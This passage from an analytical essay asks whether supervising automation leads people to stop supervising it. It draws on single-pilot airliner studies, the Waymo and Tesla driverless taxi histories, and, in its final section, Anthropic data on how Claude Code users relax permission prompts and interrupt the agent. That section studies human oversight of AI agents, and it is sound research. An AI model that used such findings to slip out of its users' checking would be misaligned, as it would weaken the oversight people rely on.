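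In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots at the controls spent two and a half hours supervising, with little to do and nobody to talk to. Their workload was comfortable, but they said they were bored throughout.

Pilots get tired even when they fly with a colleague. Antena 3's *Aproape un sfert dintre piloții europeni zboară deși sunt prea obosiți* reports a survey of nearly 7,200 pilots by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions. Three quarters said they had briefly fallen asleep without meaning to at least once while flying in the previous four weeks. The unions have an interest in the result, and tired pilots were probably more likely to respond. But even if the true share is much lower, pilots sometimes stop supervising without choosing to, and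 a second pilot who is awake can cover for them.

Waking the other pilot takes time. Rutten and colleagues found research suggesting that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. In their own experiment, they found no difference in how well crews handled an engine fire after a rest was cut short. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so they didn't test how a pilot woken by the fire would perform. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

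A pilot alone at the controls might also collapse without anyone noticing. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and a minute and a half on average, to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues looked for a machine that could detect this as well as a pilot and found none. Eye trackers may fail in bad light or with sunglasses, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies. During the cruise a pilot may also go a long time without touching anything, so a computer can't conclude much from a lack of input. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but might miss a confused pilot who still seemed awake, and cargo flights have no flight attendants.

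The third problem is that nobody checks the pilot's decisions. In the A350 experiment, one pilot who had to divert for a medical emergency chose the wrong airport. He corrected the mistake only after his colleague returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can check some predictable actions, such as a typed altitude, but the researchers knew of no system or procedure that could replace a colleague's judgment.

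They also noted that a pilot flying alone has to keep his seat belt on and can't go to the toilet, though healthy pilots go about every two hours on average.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety to two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not conclude that the practice is dangerous. The experiments had few participants, and the researchers couldn't judge whether the systems the manufacturers were developing would solve the problems, because the manufacturers didn't share the details. The conclusion still stopped the proposal, because the manufacturers had to show that it was as safe as two-pilot flying.

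Supporters of reducing the crew further have less operating experience to draw on than the makers of the DC-9-80 had. By 1981, two-person crews had been flying for over 14 years, but no airline has routinely flown large jets with only one pilot awake for hours at a time. By the rule of three, airlines would need about 3 million flights without a fatal accident to rule out a rate above one per million, and they would need some evidence to get permission for those flights. A few dozen simulator sessions can reveal problems, but can't show that very rare accidents will stay rare.

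### What regulators did next

AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that EASA wanted more research and new technology before it would recommend going further. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* says EASA will reconsider one pilot in the cruise only after manufacturers develop and test "smart cockpit" systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide an automatic safety backup. The agency had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

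Dubois, in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, called this a "change of heart", but it may only be a delay. In *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025), AFM expected Airbus to continue its research. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that by September 2026 EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, after developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne. Such systems could make flying with two pilots safer and later provide evidence for flying with one. The international pilots' federation also saw the question as open. In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, it welcomed the study but said it was "not a final verdict".

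On 29 September 2026, the FAA ended an exemption that for 40 years had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets the agency had certified for two (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) puts the number of aircraft at about 1,250. These are small jets, not airliners, but the decision goes against the idea that a smaller crew is never enlarged once people are used to it.

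### The arguments over one pilot

Supporters of smaller crews say one pilot can manage during the cruise because very little happens then. They also say the change would save airlines money on pay and training, ease the pilot shortage, and continue a trend that has already removed three people from the cockpit.

The savings are uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from extended minimum-crew operations, assuming that regulators would keep the present limits on how long pilots may work. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training. Most of the savings would come from letting two pilots fly longer routes without relief pilots, which would require longer duty limits as well as permission for one pilot to sleep.

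The shrinking of cockpit crews is also weaker evidence for single-pilot airliners than supporters suggest. Navigators and flight engineers had particular jobs, and they left the cockpit when machines could do those jobs. The second pilot is there partly to check the machines and the first pilot, and to take over if the first pilot collapses, and an autopilot doesn't do those things just by flying better.

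Manufacturers don't all agree. In *Inside Boeing's Safety Culture with Don Ruhmann*, an episode of ALPA's Air Line Pilot Podcast, Boeing's chief safety officer explained why the company is focused on two pilots. He was speaking to the union's president, who was not a neutral audience.

The unions base their case mostly on emergencies. ALPA says that pilots sitting side by side coordinate constantly, partly through nods and gestures, and that a pilot who is monitoring can quickly take over from one who falls ill. A first officer had to take over on an Air Canada flight from Newark to Halifax on 24 June 2026. IBTimes UK's *'It Was Horrifying'* reports that the captain had an apparent seizure, passengers held him down for about 40 minutes, and the first officer landed in Boston.

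ALPA also cites FAA figures for the 1980s, when all 32 cases in which a pilot became incapacitated while flying alone commercially ended in deaths, while all 51 on two-pilot scheduled airline flights ended safely. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a lone pilot who felt faint, recovered and landed might never have told anyone, while a co-pilot would have reported the same episode. The single-pilot aircraft also had no system that could land them without a pilot. Extended minimum-crew operations, unlike single-pilot operations, would have another pilot on board, though asleep. Even so, a second pilot is a good defence against the first one collapsing.

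A second pilot can also be a danger. In 2015 a Germanwings first officer locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. *Why were 4 pilots aboard flydubai flight 1073?* (Adam) reports that in September 2026 a co-pilot on a flydubai flight to Tel Aviv stabbed the captain, and two other pilots who had been sitting in the cabin landed the aircraft. Neither case supports flying with only one pilot. The Germanwings first officer was able to crash the aircraft because he was alone in the cockpit, and an airline with one pilot per flight would have to trust that pilot completely.

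### Landing without a pilot

Aviation has accepted unsupervised automation for the narrow purpose of landing a plane when its pilot can't. In 2020 the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland in a small Piper turboprop. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can start the system by pressing a button, or it can start automatically. It then chooses an airport, broadcasts radio announcements, lands and stops on the runway.

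Regulators could accept this without deciding that the machine flies as well as a pilot, because it only has to do better than passengers who can't fly. A system that replaces a healthy co-pilot has to meet a much higher standard, even if the software is similar.

The first reported use in a real emergency of the system, which is built to work without a supervisor, came in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed itself near Denver after losing cabin pressure. The two pilots on board seem to have supervised the landing. According to the aircraft's operator, they had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but chose to leave the system on and were ready to take over.

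### Why change has been slow

The most obvious reason airliners carry two pilots is that certification rules require them. European rules require two pilots on any commercial jet and on any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. But regulators can change these rules. When the FAA replaced its weight limit in 1965, it approved a jet with a two-person crew within the year. The rules therefore don't explain why regulators thought the second pilot was worth keeping.

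Airliners still carry two pilots partly because a crash can be so severe, but that can't be the only reason. Crashes were just as catastrophic in 1981, when regulators allowed airliners to fly without a flight engineer. American law also requires two pilots on large cargo aircraft, which carry hardly anyone else, although a crash could still kill people on the ground.

Pilots' unions clearly slowed the change. United flew its 737s with three-person cockpit crews for 13 years, although the manufacturer and the regulator thought two people were enough. AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In* reported in October 2026 that ALPA, which says it represents more than 80,000 pilots, still opposes single-pilot airliners. The unions lost in 1981, when the safety record was against them, but have had more success recently, as independent researchers have found gaps in the case for one pilot.

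The role of liability is harder to assess. Airlines and manufacturers would expect expensive lawsuits if an aircraft crashed with one pilot asleep, but they were asking for smaller crews in 1981, when they could also expect lawsuits after a crash.

Passengers may discourage airlines too. In 2017 the bank UBS asked about 8,000 people whether they would take a flight with no pilot. Some 54% said they were unlikely to and 17% said they were likely to, and about half said they would not buy such a ticket even if it were cheaper. Removing both pilots is a much bigger step than letting one of them sleep. Respondents also weren't looking at real fares, and most passengers don't know how many people are in the cockpit. So the survey is weak evidence of what passengers would do if a regulator approved one pilot and the airline said little about it.

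The difference between the flight engineer's case and the second pilot's probably explains more than any of these pressures. Machines had taken over most of the engineer's work, and airlines had evidence from years of flights without one. Nobody has yet built a convincing replacement for a second pilot who notices that the other is ill or has picked the wrong airport.

### Who decides

Pilots can become complacent about the autopilot and lose some of their skills, but they don't decide whether their airline flies with one pilot. Manufacturers propose it, airlines want the savings, and regulators approve or reject it. Pilots have a say through their unions, which have argued for keeping two pilots. They also have jobs to protect, so their opposition doesn't show that their trust in the automation is well calibrated.

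This limits what we can conclude from aviation about the fourth premise. Pilots have supervised reliable automation for decades and still have their jobs, but the law and the unions have protected those jobs, so the record doesn't refute the hypothesis. It shows that supervisors can become used to automation without being removed if someone else makes that decision and requires evidence that doesn't depend on how comfortable anyone feels.

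The managers and regulators who decide on crew size could also become too comfortable. They too see thousands of uneventful flights, and an airline could easily take these as proof that the second pilot does nothing. But the airline would have to show an aviation regulator that one pilot is as safe as two. Uber didn't have to do that when it cut the crew of its test cars, and a driver with partial automation can stop supervising without anyone's permission, simply by looking at his phone.

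## Driverless taxis with and without a supervised stage

Aviation regulators made manufacturers prove that one pilot was as safe as two, but companies that build self-driving cars have had more say over when to remove the driver. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, tested a supervised system on Google staff, dropped it, and years later opened a driverless taxi service. Tesla sold supervised systems to the public for about ten years before it removed the safety monitors from its first taxis. If supervised use makes people accept unsupervised cars sooner, people should have accepted Tesla's driverless taxis more readily than Waymo's.

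### Google's staff on the freeway

By autumn 2012, Google's software could drive on freeways, and its developers wanted to know whether people outside the team would find it useful. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) is the company's own account of the trial that followed. Google employees volunteered to use a Lexus for their commute. They drove to the freeway, merged, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them to pay attention constantly and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that cameras were recording them.

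The volunteers liked the car. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they also stopped paying attention, and one volunteer turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

Later accounts describe worse behaviour. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports on videos from the tests that John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, showed reporters in 2017. In them, people napped, put on makeup and fiddled with their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. DSHR's Blog quotes a New York Times article in which two former Google engineers said that employees had climbed into the back seat, climbed out of an open window and kissed while the car was moving.

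Google had also threatened to take the car away from anyone who broke the rules, according to *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Jalopnik's report on a speech Krafcik gave in Frankfurt. These people stopped watching the road within a few weeks despite the signed promise, the camera and the threatened penalty.

The accounts disagree on the trial's date and size. Google's post dates it to autumn 2012, but Krafcik's videos came from 2013. X, the Google research laboratory where the project began, says a handful of employees used the cars. In *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars*, Vanian (2016) reports that Chris Urmson, who ran the project, spoke of 140 employees testing them, though he may have been counting other tests too. Nobody has published how many of the volunteers misbehaved, for how much of the time, or what the same people did in their own cars.

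Waymo also had a reason to publicize drivers' inattention. By 2017 it was arguing publicly against systems that hand control back to a person, which its competitors were selling. But the company had described the inattention in 2015, before Krafcik's speeches, and concluding that a sleeping driver has stopped supervising does not require a control group.

The trial is also some evidence of unwarranted trust. Astro Teller, the head of Google's laboratory, said that employees paid less attention because they assumed the car would handle any incident. "The cars performed flawlessly. The people did not," he told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted in Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not*. If a volunteer drove 30 miles of freeway a day for 20 working days without a failure, those 600 miles would, by the rule of three, rule out only failure rates above one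 in 200 miles. Even if 140 people did the same, their 84,000 miles would rule out only rates above one in 28,000. That record would not justify sleeping at the wheel, though some of the volunteers may have been tired rather than trusting.

Urmson recalled one volunteer, a Porsche owner, who called the project "stupid" and joined only because he loved gadgets. After using the car, the man didn't want to give it back and had decided he was a terrible driver. This fits the on-ramp hypothesis, but Urmson doesn't report whether the man would have ridden in a car without a steering wheel.

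### Why Google gave up on supervisors

Google considered ways of keeping drivers engaged. Its post cites a 2015 government study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers almost a third of a mile in that time. Even a driver who takes the wheel quickly may not know what is going on around the car.

Krafcik told reporters that Google had seen a freeway feature as a quick way to get a product on the market. A couple of days after a test user fell asleep, the company decided to work only on cars that needed no human driver. Google wrote in its post that it also chose full autonomy because a fully autonomous car can carry people who can't drive.

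Google planned to remove the supervisors after seeing them stop watching. Its managers had lost confidence in the supervisors, and there is no sign that they had come to trust the car too much, so this is not clear evidence that supervising automation leads people to accept full autonomy. The decision also meant giving up a product that Google could have released sooner. Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, about seven years later, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

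Waymo skipped the stage in which customers supervise the car, but its own test drivers supervised from behind the wheel for years, and some early passengers rode with one of them. These drivers were trained and paid to watch, though Uber's fatal crash in Tempe showed that training and pay don't guarantee attention.

### How Tesla got to driverless taxis

Tesla released Autopilot to owners in October 2015. A year later, it began selling Full Self-Driving (FSD) and said that every car it was making had the hardware to drive itself, as UA.News' *Musk backs discount for Tesla owners transferring driver-assistance package* recounts. But no owner could use FSD on city streets until October 2020, when Tesla gave a test version, FSD Beta, to a small group. Tesla opened the beta to all North American buyers in November 2022 and renamed it FSD (Supervised) in 2024. InsideEVs' *Tesla Sold FSD To Koreans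 Who Still Can't Use It* (2026) notes that the driver has remained responsible for the car under all these names.

Tesla promised to remove the supervisor four years before any customer had supervised FSD in a city, so the plan can't have come from its customers' growing trust. Tesla added the supervisor to its sales pitch later. DSHR's Blog relays a report that Tesla inserted the word "supervised" into purchase agreements that owners had signed between 2016 and early 2024.

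The taxi service also began with a staff trial. According to Land Line, Tesla said in April 2025 that employees in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area had taken more than 1,500 supervised trips covering 15,000 miles. The public service followed within two months.

| Date | Tesla's taxi service | Who watched from inside the car |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Rides for some employees in Austin and the Bay Area | A driver |
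| June 2025 | Public rides in Austin | A safety monitor |
| January 2026 | First public rides in Austin without monitors | Nobody |
| April 2026 | Model Y taxis in Dallas | Nobody |
| July 2026 | Orlando and Tampa | Nobody |
| September 2026 | Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin | Nobody |
| November 2026 | Cybercab in Dallas; service opens in San Antonio | Nobody in Dallas; Tesla didn't say for San Antonio |

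The January date comes from UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, which says Tesla removed the operators in Austin that month. It probably didn't remove all of them at once. In late August, Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) described progress as slow and said the Austin fleet only then appeared to be fully autonomous. The dates for the Dallas taxis and the Cybercab are from Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

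By December 2026 the service covered five cities in Texas (Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio) and three in Florida (Tampa, Orlando and Miami), according to Kothari in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. In most of them it was tiny. Austin had more than 400 registered vehicles, but Fort Worth had 24 and Miami had five, according to UA.News. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the cars keep to small zones and low-speed routes and largely stay off highways. Tesla also runs a service in the Bay Area, but every car there still has a driver.

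### Whether customers' own cars can drive unsupervised

As of early December 2026, Tesla owners still have to watch the road when using FSD. In April, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that customers would "probably" get unsupervised FSD by the end of the year, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). In October, Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, moved the date to around the second quarter of 2027. Even then, Lambert reports, owners would be adding their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only in the zones where the taxis already operate.

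Trials might begin sooner. On 16 November, an Uber driver complained to Musk that he kept only 49% to 63% of fares, and said he would rather send his Model Y out without him. Musk replied that trials "may" start the next month. IBTimes UK's *'Coming Soon'* (2026) reports that Tesla had not named any cities, said which cars would qualify, or explained who would be responsible if something went wrong.

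That driver already uses FSD in his own car, according to Teslarati's *Tesla may test customer-owned Robotaxis as early as next month, Musk says* (2026). He is the kind of person the on-ramp hypothesis describes, a supervisor who wants to stop supervising, but the reason he gave was money. He might trust the car too much, or he might judge its driving accurately and think the income is worth the risk.

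Private owners may get an unsupervised Cybercab before they get an unsupervised Model Y. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month. *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* (Levin) reports a price of $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month for the software, which will work only in certain zones. Musk admitted that Tesla hadn't finished the software that would stop an owner's Cybercab from getting stuck somewhere. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla decided that the car met federal rules.

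Many people who paid for unsupervised driving will never get it in the car they bought. In 2026 Musk acknowledged that Tesla's older HW3 computer can't run FSD without supervision. Electrek estimates that about 4 million Tesla owners have that computer, according to UA.News.

### Asking less of the supervisor

Tesla still requires its customers to supervise their cars, but has gradually asked less of them. For years drivers had to keep nudging the wheel to show that they were holding it. In 2024 Tesla began relying mainly on the cabin camera, so drivers who kept their eyes on the road no longer had to do this. That change was defensible, because a hand on the wheel is poor evidence that a driver is watching the road. But in December 2025 Musk said that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them.

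Version 15, which began reaching owners on 21 November 2026, goes further. According to its release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla improved the camera's ability to monitor drivers in hats and sunglasses but made the monitoring less strict in the "higher speed" driving profiles, which drivers choose themselves. Drivers have less time to react at higher speeds, so if anything the monitoring should be stricter there.

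Tesla would presumably answer that the car needs less watching now. It says version 15 handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, but it hasn't said how it counts such cases or what baseline it used. Phil Duan, who leads self-driving work at Tesla, wrote that the improvement is hard to notice on any one drive and shows up only over millions of miles. He is right, so owners who look at the road less often after the update are relying on a claim they can't check from their own driving.

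Owners find Tesla's driver monitoring annoying and the system seems to work, so Tesla has relaxed the monitoring while still holding owners responsible. This is the strongest evidence from cars that supervised use can lead a company to weaken supervision. The title of TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) adds that those owners are "still legally in control". The relaxed monitoring doesn't show that Tesla has come to trust the car too much, because the company has data on interventions that nobody else can see.

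Tesla changed the name of Full Self-Driving in Europe to the more cautious Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany objected that the old name was misleading, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Tesla made a similar change in China but still sells the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States.

### The cars in between

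Level 3 cars, which let drivers look away until the car alerts them to take over, would have come next if drivers moved up the scale of automation one step at a time. Google had rejected that design too because, Krafcik said, its tests showed that drivers couldn't take over safely when an alert sounded.

Honda leased about 100 level 3 cars in Japan from 2021. Mercedes began selling its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 and later got permission to offer it in Nevada and California. Germany later raised the system's permitted top speed from 60 to 95 kilometres an hour. While it was on, the driver could watch a film, and Mercedes accepted responsibility for how the car drove.

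In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because demand was low and the system was expensive to make. The company shifted its focus to a level 2 system that drives on city streets as well as motorways.

At Mercedes, the supervised system outlasted Drive Pilot, which needed less supervision. Drivers in the German trial came to trust Drive Pilot, but several found its speed limit too low for regular use. Buyers seem to have cared more about where a system works than about whether they have to watch it, so Drive Pilot's failure doesn't show that buyers distrusted it.

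### Why people ride in Waymos

Waymo's passengers accepted a car with no driver, and none of them had supervised a Waymo first, because the company has never sold one. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in ten cities by the spring of 2026, according to TechCrunch figures quoted on DSHR's Blog. Some passengers will have used driver assistance in their own cars, but nobody seems to have surveyed a large sample of them, so we can't tell whether they are more likely than their neighbours to have used it.

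Low fares don't explain why people choose Waymo. Obi, a company that compares taxi fares, collected nearly 90,000 quotes in San Francisco in the spring of 2025. Waymo's quotes averaged $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Some riders were probably paying extra for novelty, and others for a quiet car to themselves.

Safety statistics probably didn't persuade many riders either, since few people read crash studies before ordering a taxi. Riding seems to matter more. The best national evidence is Pew's survey, in which people who had ridden in a driverless car were far more comfortable with the idea than everyone else. Much of that gap must come from nervous people choosing not to ride. Still, a passenger has nothing to do, so unlike a supervisor, she learns how the car behaves without her help.

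Polls in San Francisco suggest that public acceptance can come after the driver is removed. In August 2023 California's regulators let Waymo and a rival, Cruise, charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour, without waiting for the public to get comfortable and over the objections of city officials. GrowSF, a local political group friendly to technology companies, polled voters the next month and found that about 44% supported driverless taxis. In July 2025 it found that about 67% did. Cruise had left by then after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, so voters may have been judging a better company.

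Millions of Tesla owners had used Autopilot or FSD, but the company's taxi service didn't grow as fast. According to UA.News, data Tesla released in the summer showed that its taxis drove fewer miles with paying passengers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. Tesla had so few taxis on the road that the drop could reflect a shortage of cars as easily as a shortage of passengers. Still, the drop makes it hard to argue that years of supervised driving had left many people eager for driverless rides.

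### Whether Waymo's riders were right

Waymo has published much better evidence than any single driver could collect. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers on the same kinds of roads in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

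Waymo's comparison with human drivers avoids some of the faults in Tesla's. Nobody was in the driver's seat to prevent crashes, so the crash record reflects the car's own driving. The cars also can't hand difficult miles over to a person, although Waymo chooses which streets to serve and can stop service in bad weather. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check them. The crash figures for human drivers require more judgment, because many minor crashes are never reported to the police and Waymo's researchers had to estimate how many.

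Swiss Re, an insurer, provides a partly independent check. Its researchers worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have been expected to produce 78 claims for property damage and 26 for injuries over that distance, while Waymo had nine and two. The researchers also compared Waymo only with recent car models, which answers one of Philip Koopman's objections to Tesla's figures, and still found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. It is some reassurance that an insurer loses money if it gets this kind of calculation wrong, but Waymo supplied the mileage and its employees were among the authors.

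Neither study can provide much evidence about deaths. By late 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. At the average American rate, human drivers would have had two or three fatal crashes in that distance, which is too few for a useful comparison.

Driverless cars with a good average safety record can still fail in particular situations. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus, and the school district in Austin reported about 20 similar cases. Waymo recalled its software that December. The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026. That month, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, which led NHTSA to open another investigation. Waymo also stopped its service in San Antonio for five months after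 cars got stuck on flooded roads.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but every Waymo runs the same software, so thousands of cars will repeat one car's mistake until the company fixes it. Going by the figures, Waymo's passengers were still right to think they were at least as safe as in an ordinary taxi. They were right mostly because the company and its regulators had collected evidence, not because the passengers had judged it themselves.

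### Tesla's shorter record

There is much less evidence about Tesla's taxis. In July 2026 the company claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By early September it claimed a million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In December it claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that it wasn't clear whether these included supervised miles.

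The most useful figure is from Tesla's October safety report, in which the company claims no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles since January. It appears in AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), which AutoGuide says it wrote with AI and then edited. American police record about 1.7 million injury crashes a year over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, the expected number in 3.11 million miles is 1.65, and the chance of none is e^(−1.65), or 19%. Counting every vehicle involved in a crash, as a taxi company has to, nearly doubles the expected number and lowers the chance to about 5%. The record is encouraging, but an average driver could have matched it with some luck.

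Tesla's taxis also drive in easier conditions than the average driver, since they mostly avoid highways and fast roads. AutoGuide counts 43 crash reports for the service in the federal data, up from 22 in July, with a median speed of 1 mph. In one, a Cybercab with a passenger on board drove over a raised edge in a car park, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb. DSHR's Blog says that the monitored taxis in Austin crashed six times as often as taxis driven by people. This comparison is hard to interpret because human taxi drivers don't report every low-speed scrape to a federal agency.

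Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, argues that crashes involving the company's taxis have increased faster than the miles they drive, and that remote staff intervened in five cases. If they did, Tesla has moved some of the supervision out of the car. Waymo also has remote staff, who advise the cars but don't drive them. DSHR's Blog counts about 70 on duty for around 2,000 cars.

### What the supervised years gave Tesla

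Tesla's supervised stage could have helped it for engineering reasons unrelated to trust. Customers who supervise their cars also test them over billions of miles a year on every sort of road, and Tesla can learn from each time they take the wheel. Version 15 of its driving software plans the start and end of a trip from the routes that the fleet's drivers prefer, and customers' cars and the taxis use the same vision software.

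Tesla's customers also pay to use FSD. 刘 (2026) reports 1.7 million paying users in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, a Chinese business newspaper's article on the December shareholder meeting. Some bought the package outright and others subscribe. If all of them paid $99 a month, the usual American subscription price, Tesla would take in about $2 billion a year.

About 80% of the Teslas sold in South Korea since 2023 can't activate FSD, because they came from China and don't meet the rules that would allow it. According to InsideEVs, some of their owners paid as much as $6,800 for it anyway. They were paying for a promised feature, and they can't have learned to trust a system they had never switched on.

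Supervised driving could lead to driverless taxis by improving the software or by making people more willing to accept autonomy. In both cases, a company sells a supervised system, improves it, and later removes the supervisor, so the sequence alone doesn't show which explanation is right. If Tesla's taxis work because the software learned to drive from the fleet, this sequence is how engineering ought to go. It is a problem only if Tesla, its customers or its regulators accepted less evidence than they would have demanded without the years of supervised use.

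Companies have some reason to keep customers supervising their cars, because customers do it for free and are responsible for the cars' mistakes. DSHR's Blog estimated what it would cost Tesla to replace them with remote staff at Waymo's ratio of staff to cars. If FSD cars are in use only 5% as much as Waymos, 1.7 million of them would equal about 85,000 busy cars and need around 3,000 people on duty at all times. In a taxi, by contrast, the company pays the safety monitor and can't sell the monitor's seat to a passenger. That may be why Tesla removed the supervisor from its taxis first, even though its customers had been supervising the system for much longer.

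### Who let the cars go driverless

Tesla has expanded its driverless service faster in Texas and Florida because, as Kothari explains, those states have fewer regulatory obstacles. California allows driverless taxis, and Waymo runs them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Tesla lacks the permits, even though its cars are so common in the Bay Area that residents have presumably had as much chance as anyone to get used to supervised driving. Lambert attributes the lack of permits to Tesla's unwillingness to give the state the required data.

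Waymo runs driverless cars in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, and Tesla now does too, but only Tesla has sold Texans cars that drive themselves under supervision. If familiarity with supervised driving had influenced the state's decision to allow both companies, it is odd that Waymo got there first.

The dates also count against the fourth premise. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, more than five years before Tesla. But Waymo had also started earlier, in 2009, and each company took 10 or 11 years to get from its first work on a supervised system to driverless public rides. Zoox, which Amazon owns, has also put cars without steering wheels into service without selling a supervised system.

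Two or three companies are a tiny sample, and they differ in much more than whether they had a supervised stage. Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Tesla might have gone driverless later without its customers' miles and money, or earlier if it had built its taxis the way Waymo did. The sale of Cybercabs to private buyers will be a better test of the on-ramp hypothesis, because people will choose for themselves whether to own a car that nobody can take over. But if Tesla's invitations go mainly to people who already use FSD, it will be impossible to tell how much that experience influenced their choice.

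## Whether users of AI assistants follow the same path

Someone who buys a Cybercab chooses unsupervised driving once, at purchase, while programmers who use AI assistants can make a similar choice several times a day. Anthropic's assistant Claude Code reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It can ask permission before each action or go ahead without asking, and the user can switch between these settings with a keyboard shortcut.

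If supervised use leads to unsupervised use anywhere, it should be easy to see among users of AI assistants. They only have to stop checking a program they already use, without needing to trust a new machine or wait for a regulator. Most of the evidence comes from coding, where people first adopted AI agents in large numbers.

### What Claude Code's users do as they gain experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed records of how people used Claude Code and divided the work into turns. A turn starts when the assistant begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

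| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the assistant never had to ask permission | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The researchers also found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

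These figures could mean that as people get used to the assistant, they stop checking what it does. Anthropic favors the interpretation that experienced users still supervise, but instead of approving every step, they watch the work as a whole and step in when something goes wrong. That would explain why they interrupt more often.

Some arithmetic helps to test this. Suppose that experience changes only which setting people choose, and that they interrupt a fixed share *a* of turns when the assistant acts without asking and a fixed share *m* when it asks. Treating shares of sessions as shares of turns, the figures in the table require

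0.8m + 0.2a = 5%
0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

which gives a = 21% and m = 1%. So either people interrupt about 20 times as often when the assistant acts freely, or they also become quicker to interrupt in the same setting. Neither fits the idea that experienced users have simply stopped watching.

But an interruption shows only that the user noticed something. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% they stepped in because the assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correcting. New users also correct the assistant when they refuse a command at a permission prompt, but the interruption rate probably excludes these refusals. Total corrections could therefore have fallen while interruptions rose.

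Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while the assistant's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That fits calibrated trust, in which people check a tool less often as it improves. However, the company used Claude, its own AI model, to judge which sessions succeeded, and people who build a product probably know its weaknesses better than its customers do.

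### Who gets to 750 sessions

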